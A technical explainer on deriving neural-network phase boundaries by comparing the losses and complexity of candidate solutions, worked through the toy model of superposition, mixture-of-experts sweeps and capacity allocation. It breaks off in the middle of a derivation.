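# Deriving phase boundaries from competition between candidate solutions' loss and complexity

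## What it means to derive a phase boundary

A phase diagram maps the forms a system takes under different conditions. The best-known one has temperature and pressure as its axes, and its lines separate ice, liquid water and steam. Researchers draw similar diagrams for neural networks. The axes are training conditions, such as the width of a layer or the number of training examples, and each region corresponds to one way the trained network solves its task.

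A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are on average. Different arrangements of weights can reach a low loss. For example, a network trained to sort pictures might memorise every picture, or it might learn a rule that also covers new ones. A candidate solution is one such arrangement, or a family of arrangements that do the same job. Candidates compete because a network has only one set of weights at a time. The conditions that the experimenter varies are called control parameters, and a phase diagram shows which candidate is favoured under which conditions. A phase is the region of weight space around one candidate and, by extension, the part of the diagram where that candidate is favoured. A phase boundary is the set of conditions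 at which two candidates are equal on whatever quantity determines which is favoured.

With unlimited data, the loss determines which phase is preferred. With only $n$ examples, the loss alone is not enough, and the usual approach is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights that expresses which settings are plausible before seeing any data. The data turn the prior into a posterior, the distribution after $n$ examples. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, treat the loss as a negative log likelihood, so weights with a high loss make the observed data improbable. The posterior density at a setting $w$ is then proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $\varphi$ is the prior and $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples. The posterior probability of a phase is the integral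 of this density over all the settings in it. When $n$ is small, a mediocre solution surrounded by many near-equivalent settings can therefore be more probable than an accurate one that needs finely tuned weights. The free energy, the score used to compare phases at finite $n$, accounts for this by adding a measure of complexity to the loss.

### Sweeping and deriving

The direct way to make a phase diagram is to train networks at every point on a grid of conditions, inspect each one, and colour the point by what is found. This gives a swept map. One can also derive the boundaries without training, by writing down the rival solutions, computing each one's score as a function of the conditions, and solving for the conditions at which two scores are equal. Materials scientists compute phase diagrams of alloys similarly, from a model of the energy of each possible phase.

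Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a simple case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two signals are each on with probability $p$, independently, and a network has to encode both in a single number and then reconstruct them. A dedicated solution sends the first signal and always reports the second as off, with an expected squared error of $p$. A shared solution sends the first signal minus the second, and reads a positive number as "first on" and a negative number as "second on". It fails only when both are on, because the difference is then zero and it gets both wrong, so its expected squared error is $2p^2$. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/2$, and below that value the shared solution has the lower error.

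A sweep over $p$ would have found the same point, to within the grid spacing. The calculation also explains why the boundary is there (coincidences become rare much faster than single signals do) and shows what would move it. If the dedicated solution reports the average value $p$ for the missing signal instead of zero, its error drops to $p(1-p)$, and the tie with an unchanged shared solution moves to $p = 1/3$. A derived boundary therefore holds only among the candidate solutions considered, each tuned as well as it can be. Swept maps, as Shi and colleagues point out, describe the solutions that training reached, and training does not always reach the best one.

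### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced a small network in *Toy Models of Superposition* that is a standard test bed for both methods. They wanted to know when a network uses superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at some spot in an image or the mention of a particular person in a text. Most features are absent from most inputs, and the model reproduces this sparsity.

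Its input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that a feature is active is its density, $p = 1 - S$. A matrix $W$ squeezes the $n$ numbers into $m$ hidden ones, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the same matrix transposed expands them again:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

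ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets, the biases. The network has to give back its own input, and the loss is the squared error weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden space. The network represents the feature if the column's length is near 1 and does not represent it if the length is near 0.

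Two forces shape the outcome, and they are easiest to see with the ReLU taken away. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum is called feature benefit, and each feature's term in it shrinks to zero as the feature's direction approaches length 1. The second sum is interference, a penalty for every pair of directions that are not at right angles. In a linear network, this penalty always outweighs the benefit of representing more features than there are dimensions, so the best network represents only the $m$ most important features.

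The ReLU changes the price of interference. Take the inputs in which exactly one feature is active, at full strength. Their contribution to the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

If two directions point away from each other, $W_j\cdot W_i$ is negative, the ReLU cuts it to zero, and the interference adds nothing to the loss. Two features can therefore share a dimension without increasing it by lying on one line in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair, as long as they never occur together. When they occur together, each subtracts from the other. With zero biases, inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 come back as 0.3 and 0.

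How often that happens depends on the density. Grouping the inputs by the number of active features gives

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1}L_1 + \dots + p^n L_n$$

where $L_k$ is the loss from inputs with $k$ active features. $L_0$ only penalises positive biases. As $p$ shrinks, the terms from $L_2$ upwards fade relative to $L_1$, and with them most of the cost of sharing. Density is therefore a natural control parameter. It changes what interference costs without any change to the network, while importance sets what it costs to drop a feature. Elhage and colleagues varied both for two features in one hidden dimension. They drew one diagram from trained networks and another from closed-form losses of three candidates, and abrupt changes of solution appear in both.

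### A swept map of mixture-of-experts models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, applied the sweep to a toy mixture-of-experts model. Mixture-of-experts models, a design many large language models use, consist of several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only a few of them. In the toy version, each expert has the same architecture as the network above but its own weights, and for the phase diagrams the router picks one expert per input.

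The sweep covered three model sizes (two features in one hidden dimension, three in one, and three in two), with anywhere from one expert to as many experts as features. The grid varied sparsity from 0.1 to 1 and the importance of the last feature from 0.1 to 3 times that of the others. For each cell, Chaudhari and colleagues trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest loss. They coloured the cell, separately for each expert, by the length of the last feature's direction and its overlap with the other directions.

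With a single expert, the model reproduced the sharp boundaries of the original toy model, but with more experts the boundaries mostly became gradual. With two features and one dimension, the single network drops the last feature when inputs are dense, whereas the mixture largely keeps it. In several of the diagrams for three features and two experts, ignored, dedicated and superposed features are heavily mixed at sparsities from roughly 0.48 to 0.7.

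The map shows that adding a router changes the outcome, but not why. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that shared and dedicated representations have comparable losses in the mixed window, so training does not consistently settle on either. That is plausible, but nobody has computed the two losses, and poor training could produce the same speckle. The loss does vary more from cell to cell as experts are added, which Chaudhari and colleagues attribute to unstable training despite the ten attempts. But this variation is greatest when there are as many experts as features, and the mixed window appears with two experts and three features, so unstable training does not neatly explain the window either.

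None of the boundaries in this map is derived. The appendix gives a verbal argument that routing already separates features and so lowers the pressure to share dimensions. It also gives a construction that needs no superposition because it has a separate expert for every combination of active features. The construction proves that such a solution exists when inputs are sparse enough and there are enough experts. It doesn't give the losses of competing solutions at a given sparsity and importance, which would have to be set equal to locate a boundary. A derivation would need candidate solutions that specify the router and the experts together. It would also have to score them on the loss used in this sweep, which has an extra term that rewards spreading inputs evenly over the experts.

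### First-order and continuous transitions

Sharp and gradual changes in a phase diagram can reflect different mechanisms. In a first-order transition, two separate minima coexist and their scores cross, so the best solution jumps from one to the other. In a continuous transition, a single minimum moves smoothly and some feature of it grows from zero.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give the textbook formulas for both. Let $a$ measure how much of some structure a solution contains, and let $s(a)$ be the score to minimise. The simplest continuous case is

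$$s(a) = \tfrac{r}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{u}{4}a^4, \qquad u>0$$

where $r$ varies with the control parameter. For positive $r$ the minimum lies at $a=0$. For negative $r$ it lies at $a=\pm\sqrt{-r/u}$, which starts from zero and grows. The boundary is $r=0$, where the old solution loses its stability and the new one splits off from it. At that point they are the same solution, so their scores tie trivially.

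For a first-order transition, flip the sign of the middle term and add a higher one to keep the score from running off to minus infinity:

$$s(a) = \tfrac{r}{2}a^2 - \tfrac{u}{4}a^4 + \tfrac{v}{6}a^6, \qquad u,v>0$$

Now a second minimum appears away from zero while the first still exists. Setting their scores equal gives a boundary at $r = 3u^2/16v$, where the best $a^2$ jumps from 0 to $3u/4v$. Since $r$ is still positive there, $a=0$ remains a local minimum. A network in that minimum has no downhill path out, so gradient training may stay in the old solution well past the boundary. Near a first-order boundary, the colours on a swept map can therefore show the old solution where the new one already has the lower score.

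Small changes in architecture can determine which kind of transition occurs. Lavie and colleagues study a network that must copy the previous item in a sequence using attention, a mechanism that weighs the positions of the input against each other. With the usual softmax attention, which normalises those weights to sum to one, the best solution jumps to copying at about 300 training examples. With linear attention, a continuous transition first leads to equal attention everywhere. Copying then takes over in a crossover, a smooth change that may be quick. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, find a similar split in networks without nonlinearity when they vary the strength of a penalty on large weights. The transitions are continuous with one hidden layer and first-order with more.

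The toy model of superposition also has both first-order and continuous changes. Elhage and colleagues confirm that the change in their two-feature calculation is first-order, because the candidates' loss curves cross. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) train the model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and widen the hidden layer. The fraction of features represented rises continuously until it reaches one. They also derive a boundary and draw it over a swept map of trained networks, so readers can check the derivation directly against the sweep.

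Physicists reserve "phase transition" for a change that becomes perfectly sharp in the limit of an infinitely large system. Elhage and colleagues say they use "phase change" more loosely, for any discontinuous change. The looser sense is adequate for comparing losses, because the lower of two crossing curves has a kink at the crossing, and the best weights jump there, at any network size. A posterior, however, spreads its probability over both solutions. In the setting of Lavie and colleagues, the ratio of the worse solution's probability to the better one's is roughly $e^{-\Lambda\Delta s}$, where $\Delta s$ is the difference in score and $\Lambda$ is a factor that grows with the size of the system. If $\Lambda\Delta s$ is 1, the better solution is about 2.7 times as probable; if it is 10, about 22,000 times. At finite size, the boundary is therefore a region where both solutions have appreciable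 probability, and it narrows to a line only as $\Lambda$ grows. Similarly, the continuous transition that Guo and colleagues describe is strictly sharp only when the active features and the hidden dimensions are both numerous and both far fewer than the total number of features.

### The order of work

To derive a phase boundary, a researcher first chooses which conditions to vary, because each candidate solution's score must be a function of them. The researcher then lists the candidates, which can be found through algebra, symmetry or inspection of trained networks. Leaving one out can make the rest of the derivation wrong. Each candidate's score is its loss, plus its complexity if the data are finite. The boundary lies where two candidates have equal scores and no third scores lower. A claim about the posterior needs to be tested on samples from the posterior, and a claim about training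 needs to be tested on trained networks, because a network can stay in one solution after the posterior has shifted to another. The researcher should wait until after this test to ask whether the calculation explains the change of mechanism or only locates it.

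## Comparing losses: two features in one dimension

The smallest toy model that allows superposition has two features and one hidden dimension. Its losses are simple enough to calculate by hand, and Elhage and colleagues drew their first phase diagram for it.

The two features are independent and have the same density $p$, and active values are again uniform between 0 and 1. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$. The matrix $W$ shrinks to a pair of numbers $[w_1, w_2]$. The network computes a single hidden number $h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and returns

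$$x_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1h + b_1), \qquad x_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2h + b_2)$$

Elhage and colleagues consider three candidate solutions. $W=[1,0]$ dedicates the hidden number to the first feature and ignores the second, $W=[0,1]$ does the reverse, and $W=[1,-1]$ stores both as an antipodal pair. Flipping the sign of both weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so $[-1,1]$ is not a separate candidate. The losses below are averages over the whole input distribution, which amounts to assuming unlimited data. With a finite data set, the comparison would also depend on complexity.

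### The three losses

Take $W=[1,0]$ first. The hidden number equals $x_1$, so with $b_1=0$ the network returns the first feature exactly. The second output doesn't depend on the input at all, because $w_2=0$. It is just the constant $b_2$, and the best constant guess under squared error is the mean. A feature's mean is $p/2$ and its mean square is $p/3$ (an active feature has mean $1/2$ and mean square $1/3$). With $b_2 = p/2$ the remaining error is the variance, and the loss is

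$$L_{[1,0]} = I\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

For $W=[0,1]$ the same error falls on the first feature, which has importance 1:

$$L_{[0,1]} = \frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

The antipodal solution with zero biases returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. It makes an error only when both features are active. The larger value then comes back reduced by the smaller one, and the smaller one comes back as zero, so both errors equal the smaller of the two values. Call it $t$. Two uniform values both exceed $t$ with probability $(1-t)^2$, so the smaller one has density $2(1-t)$, and its mean square is

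$$\int_0^1 t^2\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \frac{2}{3}-\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

Both features are active with probability $p^2$, which gives

$$L_{[1,-1]} = \frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6}$$

As with on/off signals, the loss from sharing shrinks faster than the loss from ignoring a feature as $p$ falls. Sharing therefore has the lower loss once features are rare enough, no matter how unimportant the second feature is.

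### The boundaries

Setting $L_{[1,0]}$ equal to $L_{[1,-1]}$ and multiplying both sides by $12/p$ gives $I(4-3p) = 2p(1+I)$, so the boundary is

$$I = \frac{2p}{4-5p}$$

The boundary between $[0,1]$ and the antipodal pair is the reciprocal, $I = (4-5p)/2p$, because swapping the names of the two features and dividing the loss by $I$ turns one comparison into the other. The two dedicated solutions have equal loss at $I=1$. All three lines meet at the triple point, where $2p = 4-5p$, which gives $p = 4/7 \approx 0.571$ and $I=1$.

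At $p=0.1$, the formula puts the boundary at $I = 0.2/3.5 \approx 0.057$. Each feature has variance $0.0333-0.0025 = 0.0308$, so ignoring the second feature gives a loss of $0.057\times0.0308 \approx 0.00176$. Sharing the dimension gives the same loss, $1.057\times0.01/6 \approx 0.00176$. At $I=0.1$, sharing has the lower loss, 0.0018 compared with 0.0031 for ignoring the second feature. At $I=0.03$, ignoring it has the lower loss, 0.0009 compared with 0.0017 for sharing. A feature active a tenth of the time is therefore worth storing even if its errors count only a tenth as much as those of the other feature. For very rare features, the boundary is close to $I=p/2$, so at $p=0.01$ the two losses are roughly equal when the second feature is 200 times less important than the first.

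A tie between two candidates is a phase boundary only if no third candidate has a lower loss there. At $p=0.7$, the formula gives a tie between $[1,0]$ and $[1,-1]$ at $I=2.8$, where both have a loss of about 0.31. But $[0,1]$ has a loss of 0.11 there, so this tie is not a phase boundary. When $p>4/7$, the antipodal pair never has the lowest loss, so the only boundary is between the dedicated solutions.

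### What the bias contributes

Without biases, the network returns zero for an ignored feature, so the loss from that feature is its full mean square, $p/3$, instead of its variance. The antipodal loss does not change, since that solution already had no biases.

| Candidate | Best bias on the ignored feature | No biases |
|---|---|---|
| $[1,0]$ | $I(p/3-p^2/4)$ | $Ip/3$ |
| $[0,1]$ | $p/3-p^2/4$ | $p/3$ |
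| $[1,-1]$ | $(1+I)p^2/6$ | $(1+I)p^2/6$ |
| Boundary between $[1,0]$ and $[1,-1]$ | $I=2p/(4-5p)$ | $I=p/(2-p)$ |
| Triple point | $p=4/7,\ I=1$ | $p=1,\ I=1$ |

Removing the bias barely matters for rare features: at $p=0.1$, the boundary moves from 0.057 to 0.053. It matters much more when the features are equally important. Without biases, the antipodal pair has the lowest loss of the three at every density below 1. With an adjustable constant on the ignored feature, the pair has the lowest loss only below 0.571. The bias helps so much at high density because a feature that is nearly always active has a mean far from zero. At $p=1$, predicting the mean cuts the loss from ignoring a feature from $1/3$ to $1/12$.

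The boundary also depends on the distribution of feature values. With on/off signals, the corresponding ties were at $p=1/3$ and $p=1/2$. Graded values interfere less when both features are active. The squared error on each then averages $1/6$, half of an active feature's mean square, whereas two on/off signals cancel completely. Elhage and colleagues call their choice of the uniform distribution arbitrary, so the exact value $4/7$ has little significance. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated their diagrams and reported that they look quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU.

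### Every candidate has to be at its best

The shift caused by the bias is an example of a general problem. A phase is a region of weight space, and its loss is the lowest loss in that region. A candidate with fixed weights is a single point in the region, so its loss is an upper bound on the loss of the phase. If one candidate has been tuned more than the other, the derived boundary is shifted in favour of the more tuned one.

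By this standard the comparison with biases is still unfair, now to the antipodal pair, because its biases were kept at zero while the dedicated candidates had their best bias. When both features are active, both of the pair's outputs are too low, so a small positive bias reduces the error. The bias also adds error on inputs where the output was exactly right, but the added error grows with the square of the bias while the reduction grows in proportion to it, so some positive bias always lowers the loss. At the triple point the best bias is about 0.11, which lowers the antipodal loss by about 12%. With the best bias at each density, the tie at equal importance moves from 0.571 to about 0.63.

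The weights need tuning too. Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, solves the model without biases exactly for two equally important features. The best antipodal weights turn out to be

$$w_1 = -w_2 = \sqrt{\frac{8-5p}{8-6p}}$$

or the same with the signs flipped. They equal 1 for very rare features and rise to about 1.22 at $p=1$, because larger weights partly make up for outputs that are too low when both features are active. Putting them into the loss gives

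$$L = \frac{p^2(32-25p)}{24(4-3p)}$$

in place of $p^2/3$. At $p=1$ this is 0.292, against 0.333 for a dedicated solution. The bias-free triple point at $p=1$ was therefore a product of the fixed weights. Once the pair is at its best, it has a lower loss than a dedicated solution at every density, and the two never tie at equal importance. Gerraty does find a crossing at $p\approx0.582$, but with a fourth solution, absent from the list above, in which the two weights are equal.

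Unequal importance opens up another way to tune the pair. Suppose that both features are rare and that $I$ is of the same order as $p$, which is where the boundary lies. The first weight then has to stay very close to 1, because any error on the first feature alone costs an amount proportional to $p$, while everything else in the comparison is of order $p^2$. The second weight is free. Write it as $-a$, so that $a=0$ is the dedicated solution and $a=1$ the standard antipodal pair. When only the second feature is active, the network returns $a^2x_2$ instead of $x_2$. When both are active, the error on the first feature is the smaller of $x_1$ and $ax_2$, which has mean square $a^2/3 - a^3/6$. Keeping only the leading terms,

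$$L(a) \approx \frac{Ip}{3}(1-a^2)^2 + p^2\left(\frac{a^2}{3}-\frac{a^3}{6}\right)$$

The fixed candidates $a=0$ and $a=1$ tie at $I=p/2$, as before. But at that point $a=1$ is not the best antipodal solution. The best is $a=3/4$, with a loss about 11% lower. The true tie, found by requiring that $L(a)=L(0)$ and that $L$ has a minimum at $a$, is at

$$a = 2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.59, \qquad I = \frac{2+\sqrt2}{8}\,p \approx 0.43\,p$$

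Biases change this only by terms of higher order in $p$. Fixing the weights therefore puts the boundary about 17% too high and misdescribes the solution on the other side. Just across the boundary, the less important feature has a weight of about $-0.59$, which reduces its interference with the more important feature.

Shi and colleagues build the same requirement into their "superposition benefit". They subtract the lowest loss that overlapping directions can reach from the lowest loss that non-overlapping directions can reach in the same number of dimensions, allowing each side the best decoder of an agreed type. The difference in loss between two particular reconstructions doesn't necessarily equal this benefit. In the two-feature case, the fixed candidates still reproduce the main pattern of the diagram. Sharing is best when features are rare, and the density at which it stops being best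 is highest when the features are equally important. The exact position of the lines depends on the tuning.

### Why the transition is first-order

The two-feature losses show the kink that marks a first-order transition. As $I$ increases from zero at $p=0.1$, the lowest loss rises with slope 0.0308 up to the boundary and 0.0017 beyond it. The slope is the mean squared error on the second feature. At the boundary, that error drops by a factor of about 18 and the error on the first feature jumps from zero to 0.0017, while the total loss stays the same.

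In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) define the order of a transition as the order of the lowest derivative of the minimum loss that jumps, so a kink is a first-order transition. They also prove that the minimum loss itself can't jump in a network with a finite number of layers, including ordinary nonlinear ones. Experimenters sometimes see the training loss jump as they change a setting, which Ziyin and Ueda attribute to training getting stuck in a local minimum. Their experiments with linear networks show the same dependence on depth that Ladewig and colleagues describe.

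Comparing a short list of fixed candidates can make a smooth transition look first-order. Three fixed points in weight space have three separate loss curves, and the minimum of these curves always has a kink where the lowest two cross. If the true minimum moved smoothly from $[1,0]$ to $[1,-1]$, comparing the two endpoints would still suggest a first-order transition. The crossing shows a first-order transition only if the two solutions are separate minima at the point where their losses are equal.

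The rare-feature loss makes it possible to check. Multiplied out, and leaving aside the constant, it is

$$\frac{p(p-2I)}{3}\,a^2 - \frac{p^2}{6}\,a^3 + \frac{Ip}{3}\,a^4$$

The negative cubic term creates a second minimum, as the negative quartic term does in the textbook formula for a first-order transition. This minimum appears at $I\approx0.415p$ and becomes the lower of the two at $0.427p$, while the dedicated solution remains a local minimum until $I=0.5p$. The transition is therefore first-order even with the weights free to adjust. At the transition, $a$ jumps only to about $0.59$, then grows smoothly towards 1 as $I$ increases. A network that starts in the dedicated solution can stay there under gradient training until $I$ is about 17% above the true boundary.

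### The derived and trained diagrams

For the trained diagram, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured the diagram by the length of the second feature's direction and by how much the first feature overlaps with it.

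On these axes, the formulas above give a wedge of superposition with its tip at the triple point. The wedge is symmetric about $I=1$ if importance is on a logarithmic scale. At the edges of the plot, where one feature is ten times as important as the other, the wedge's boundary is at a density of 0.16. Below that density, the antipodal pair has the lowest loss everywhere in the plot.

The trained and derived diagrams have the same overall layout, as well as abrupt changes of solution. Both show a region where the network ignores the second feature, one where it gives that feature the whole dimension, and one with superposition, which appears only when features are sparse enough. This is good evidence that the competition between these losses shapes what training finds. It's weaker evidence about exactly where the boundaries lie, because the diagrams are compared by eye and tuning the candidates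 moves the lines by an amount that is easy to miss on a coloured grid.

The trained diagram is blurred around the triple point. Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, offers an explanation in a comment published with the paper. He solved the bias-free loss exactly and found that the best weights can differ noticeably from the fixed ones, and that in part of the diagram these weights change smoothly with sparsity. Intermediate weights would be expected to produce intermediate colours. The averaging could add to the blur, since nine networks split between two solutions also produce an intermediate colour. McGrath also found that close to a transition the best solution can have a much smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting weights from which training reaches it) than a worse one. Some networks in a cell may therefore have settled in the worse solution, and discarding one in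 ten would not remove them all.

Elhage and colleagues repeated the comparison with three features in two dimensions, varying the importance of the third. They identify each candidate by the direction in feature space that it discards:

- $[0,0,1]$: the network ignores the third feature and gives the other two a dimension each.
- $[1,0,0]$: it ignores one of the other features instead.
- $[0,1,1]$: it puts the third feature in an antipodal pair with one of the others.
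- $[1,1,0]$: it pairs the first two features and gives the third its own dimension.

The two-feature results are enough to derive this diagram, because the two dimensions are at right angles and don't interfere, so their losses add. The losses, in the order of the list and with the best bias on any ignored feature, are $I(p/3-p^2/4)$, $p/3-p^2/4$, $(1+I)p^2/6$ and $p^2/3$. For $I<1$ the boundary of superposition is the same curve as before, $I=2p/(4-5p)$. For $I>1$ it is the line $p=4/7$. The importance of the third feature doesn't affect this line, because that feature has its own dimension on both sides and the solutions differ only in how they treat the other two. All four regions meet at $p=4/7$, $I=1$.

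The comparison leaves out a fifth candidate, which discards $[1,1,1]$ and spreads all three features over the plane at angles of 120 degrees. Shi and colleagues show that this triangle recovers any single active feature perfectly, as an antipodal pair does, so it could compete with the other four. With two features active, each output is reduced by half of the other feature's value, and the mean squared error on each is $1/16$. Adding up the three possible pairs gives a loss of $(2+I)p^2/8$ when features are rare. At $I=1$ this is $0.375p^2$, while the candidates with one antipodal pair have a loss of $0.333p^2$. The triangle does not beat the best of the four at any other importance either, so leaving it out does not change which candidate has the lowest loss when features are rare. This calculation covers only a regular triangle of unit length.

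### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found is a regular pentagon. They then varied how often one feature was active and kept the other four at 5%. The other features moved smoothly away from that feature as it became more frequent and toward it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed, and the best solution no longer represented that feature and arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs at right angles.

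The formulas for the smaller cases show part of the reason. If four features have density $p$ and the fifth has density $q$, two antipodal pairs have a loss of $2p^2/3$, and ignoring the fifth feature adds $q/3-q^2/4$. With $p=0.05$, the total falls from 0.018 to 0.008 as $q$ drops from 0.05 to 0.02. Almost all of this loss comes from the ignored feature, so the total shrinks nearly in proportion to $q$. A pentagon benefits less when one feature becomes rarer, because the other four still interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are only 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap positively and the ReLU alone can't remove the interference. The network also needs negative biases, and longer weights to compensate for them.

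Elhage and colleagues located this transition by plotting the losses of trained networks instead of writing down a formula for each shape. Gradient descent has trouble moving from one shape to another, and in two dimensions it often ends in a suboptimal solution, so they trained each network several times and kept the lowest loss. The failed runs, in which networks got stuck as pentagons after the pentagon had stopped being optimal or as pairs before pairs became optimal, extended each shape's loss curve past the crossing. The two curves cross, which confirms that the collapse is first-order. Because training had adjusted the weights and biases of every network on those curves, the crossing does not depend on a choice of fixed weights.

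## Checking that no rival solution is missing

Elhage and colleagues compared three candidate solutions for two features in one dimension. Tom McGrath solved the bias-free loss exactly and found a fourth, which moves some of the bias-free boundaries.

The calculation covers every pair of weights, not just three chosen pairs. It treats an inactive feature's zeros as a point mass in the input distribution, then removes the ReLU by integrating only over inputs that make its argument positive. This gives the whole loss surface, including every minimum. When features are dense and both are important, one minimum has both weights close to $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, with the same sign. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime, in which the network adds the two features together and can no longer distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution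 for uncorrelated features.

### The confused-feature solution

With $W=[1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2]$ and no biases, both outputs equal $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The two errors are $(x_1-x_2)/2$ and its negative. The mean square of the difference between two independent, identically distributed features is twice their variance, so each squared error averages half the variance of one feature, and the loss is

$$L = (1+I)\left(\frac{p}{6}-\frac{p^2}{8}\right)$$

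The bias-free losses of the other candidates were $Ip/3$ and $p/3$ for the dedicated solutions and $(1+I)p^2/6$ for the antipodal pair. Against the antipodal pair, the factor $1+I$ cancels, and the confused-feature solution has the lower loss whenever $p>4/7$. Against $[1,0]$, it has the lower loss when

$$I > \frac{4-3p}{4+3p}$$

and against $[0,1]$ when $I$ is below the reciprocal of that. The lines meet at two triple points, both at $p=4/7$, with $I=0.4$ and $I=2.5$.

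At $p=0.8$ and equal importance, the omitted confused-feature solution has a loss of 0.107, half that of the antipodal pair (0.213), which had won the three-candidate comparison. A dedicated solution has a loss of 0.267.

This happens because the network has no bias, so it can reproduce the average input only through its single hidden number. The average input is $(p/2,\,p/2)$, which lies exactly along the direction $[1,1]$, and when features are dense the average accounts for much of the squared error. With biases, the network can output the average without using the hidden number. Only the variance then contributes to each dedicated solution's loss. The confused-feature solution's loss is exactly halfway between the two dedicated losses, so it can't be lower than both, and it ties with them only at $I=1$. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with biases, so this rival overturns the bias-free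 diagram but not theirs.

### Which of the new boundaries are jumps

McGrath reports that the transition between the antipodal and confused-feature solutions appears to be discontinuous. A short argument confirms this for equal importance. One of the weights has to change sign between the two solutions, so it must pass through zero. A bias-free network with one weight at zero always returns zero for that feature, so its loss is at least $p/3$. At $p=4/7$ that is 0.190, while both solutions have a loss of 0.109. They are therefore separate minima with a barrier between them, and the transition is first-order.

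Tuning the weights barely moves this boundary. Among solutions with two equal weights, $1/\sqrt2$ is the best value at every density and importance, so tuning can improve only the antipodal solution. Optimizing the antipodal pair's weights moves the tie at equal importance from 0.571 to 0.582, the crossing that Gerraty found.

The boundary with the dedicated solution is a different matter. Take weights $[\cos\theta,\,\sin\theta]$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees. The hidden number is never negative, the ReLU does nothing, and the loss works out as

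$$L(\theta) = (\sin^2\theta + I\cos^2\theta)\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\sin2\theta\right)$$

The dedicated solution is $\theta=0$ and the confused-feature solution is $\theta=45°$. At $p=0.8$ they tie at $I=0.25$ with a loss of 0.067, but $\theta\approx22.5°$, with weights of about $[0.92,\,0.38]$, has a lower loss of 0.055 there. The best direction rotates smoothly as $I$ rises instead of jumping from one solution to the other, so the "boundary" marks a point partway through the rotation. McGrath similarly saw the best weights change smoothly with sparsity.

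The formula gives a nonzero slope of $-Ip^2/2$ at $\theta=0$, so $[1,0]$ is not a minimum without biases. This was visible from the start, and following the slope downhill would have led to the missing solution.

Training is a less reliable way to find missing solutions, because the best solution may have a small basin of attraction. If training reaches a solution from 5% of starting points, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time.

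### Minimising over every allocation

In some models, one can skip the list and minimise over all solutions at once. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, do this by asking how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the capacity $C_i$ of feature $i$ by comparing its overlaps with its own length, which amounts to

$$\frac{1}{C_i} = 1+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}{\|W_i\|^4}$$

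A feature's capacity is 1 when its direction is at right angles to all the others, 1/2 when it belongs to an antipodal pair of equal length, and by convention 0 when the network does not represent it. The capacities add up to at most $m$, the number of hidden dimensions.

Their network has a different task from the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. It has to output a single number, $y=\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. It has fewer hidden units than there are features, and each unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

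$$L = (k-1)\sum_i(\|W_i\|^2-v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i\ne j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

Here $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. Sparsity raises $k$: if an active feature is uniform on a range symmetric about zero, then $k=9/(5p)$ at density $p$, which gives 3 at $p=0.6$ and 9 at $p=0.2$. As in the linear model, the first sum is the benefit of representing features and the second is interference.

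Let $\ell_i=\|W_i\|^2$. The interference sum can be rewritten in terms of the capacities:

$$L = (k-1)\sum_i(\ell_i-v_i)^2 + 2\sum_i \ell_i^2\left(\frac{1}{C_i}-1\right)$$

For fixed capacities, the best lengths satisfy

$$\frac{\ell_i}{C_i}=\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i+2}$$

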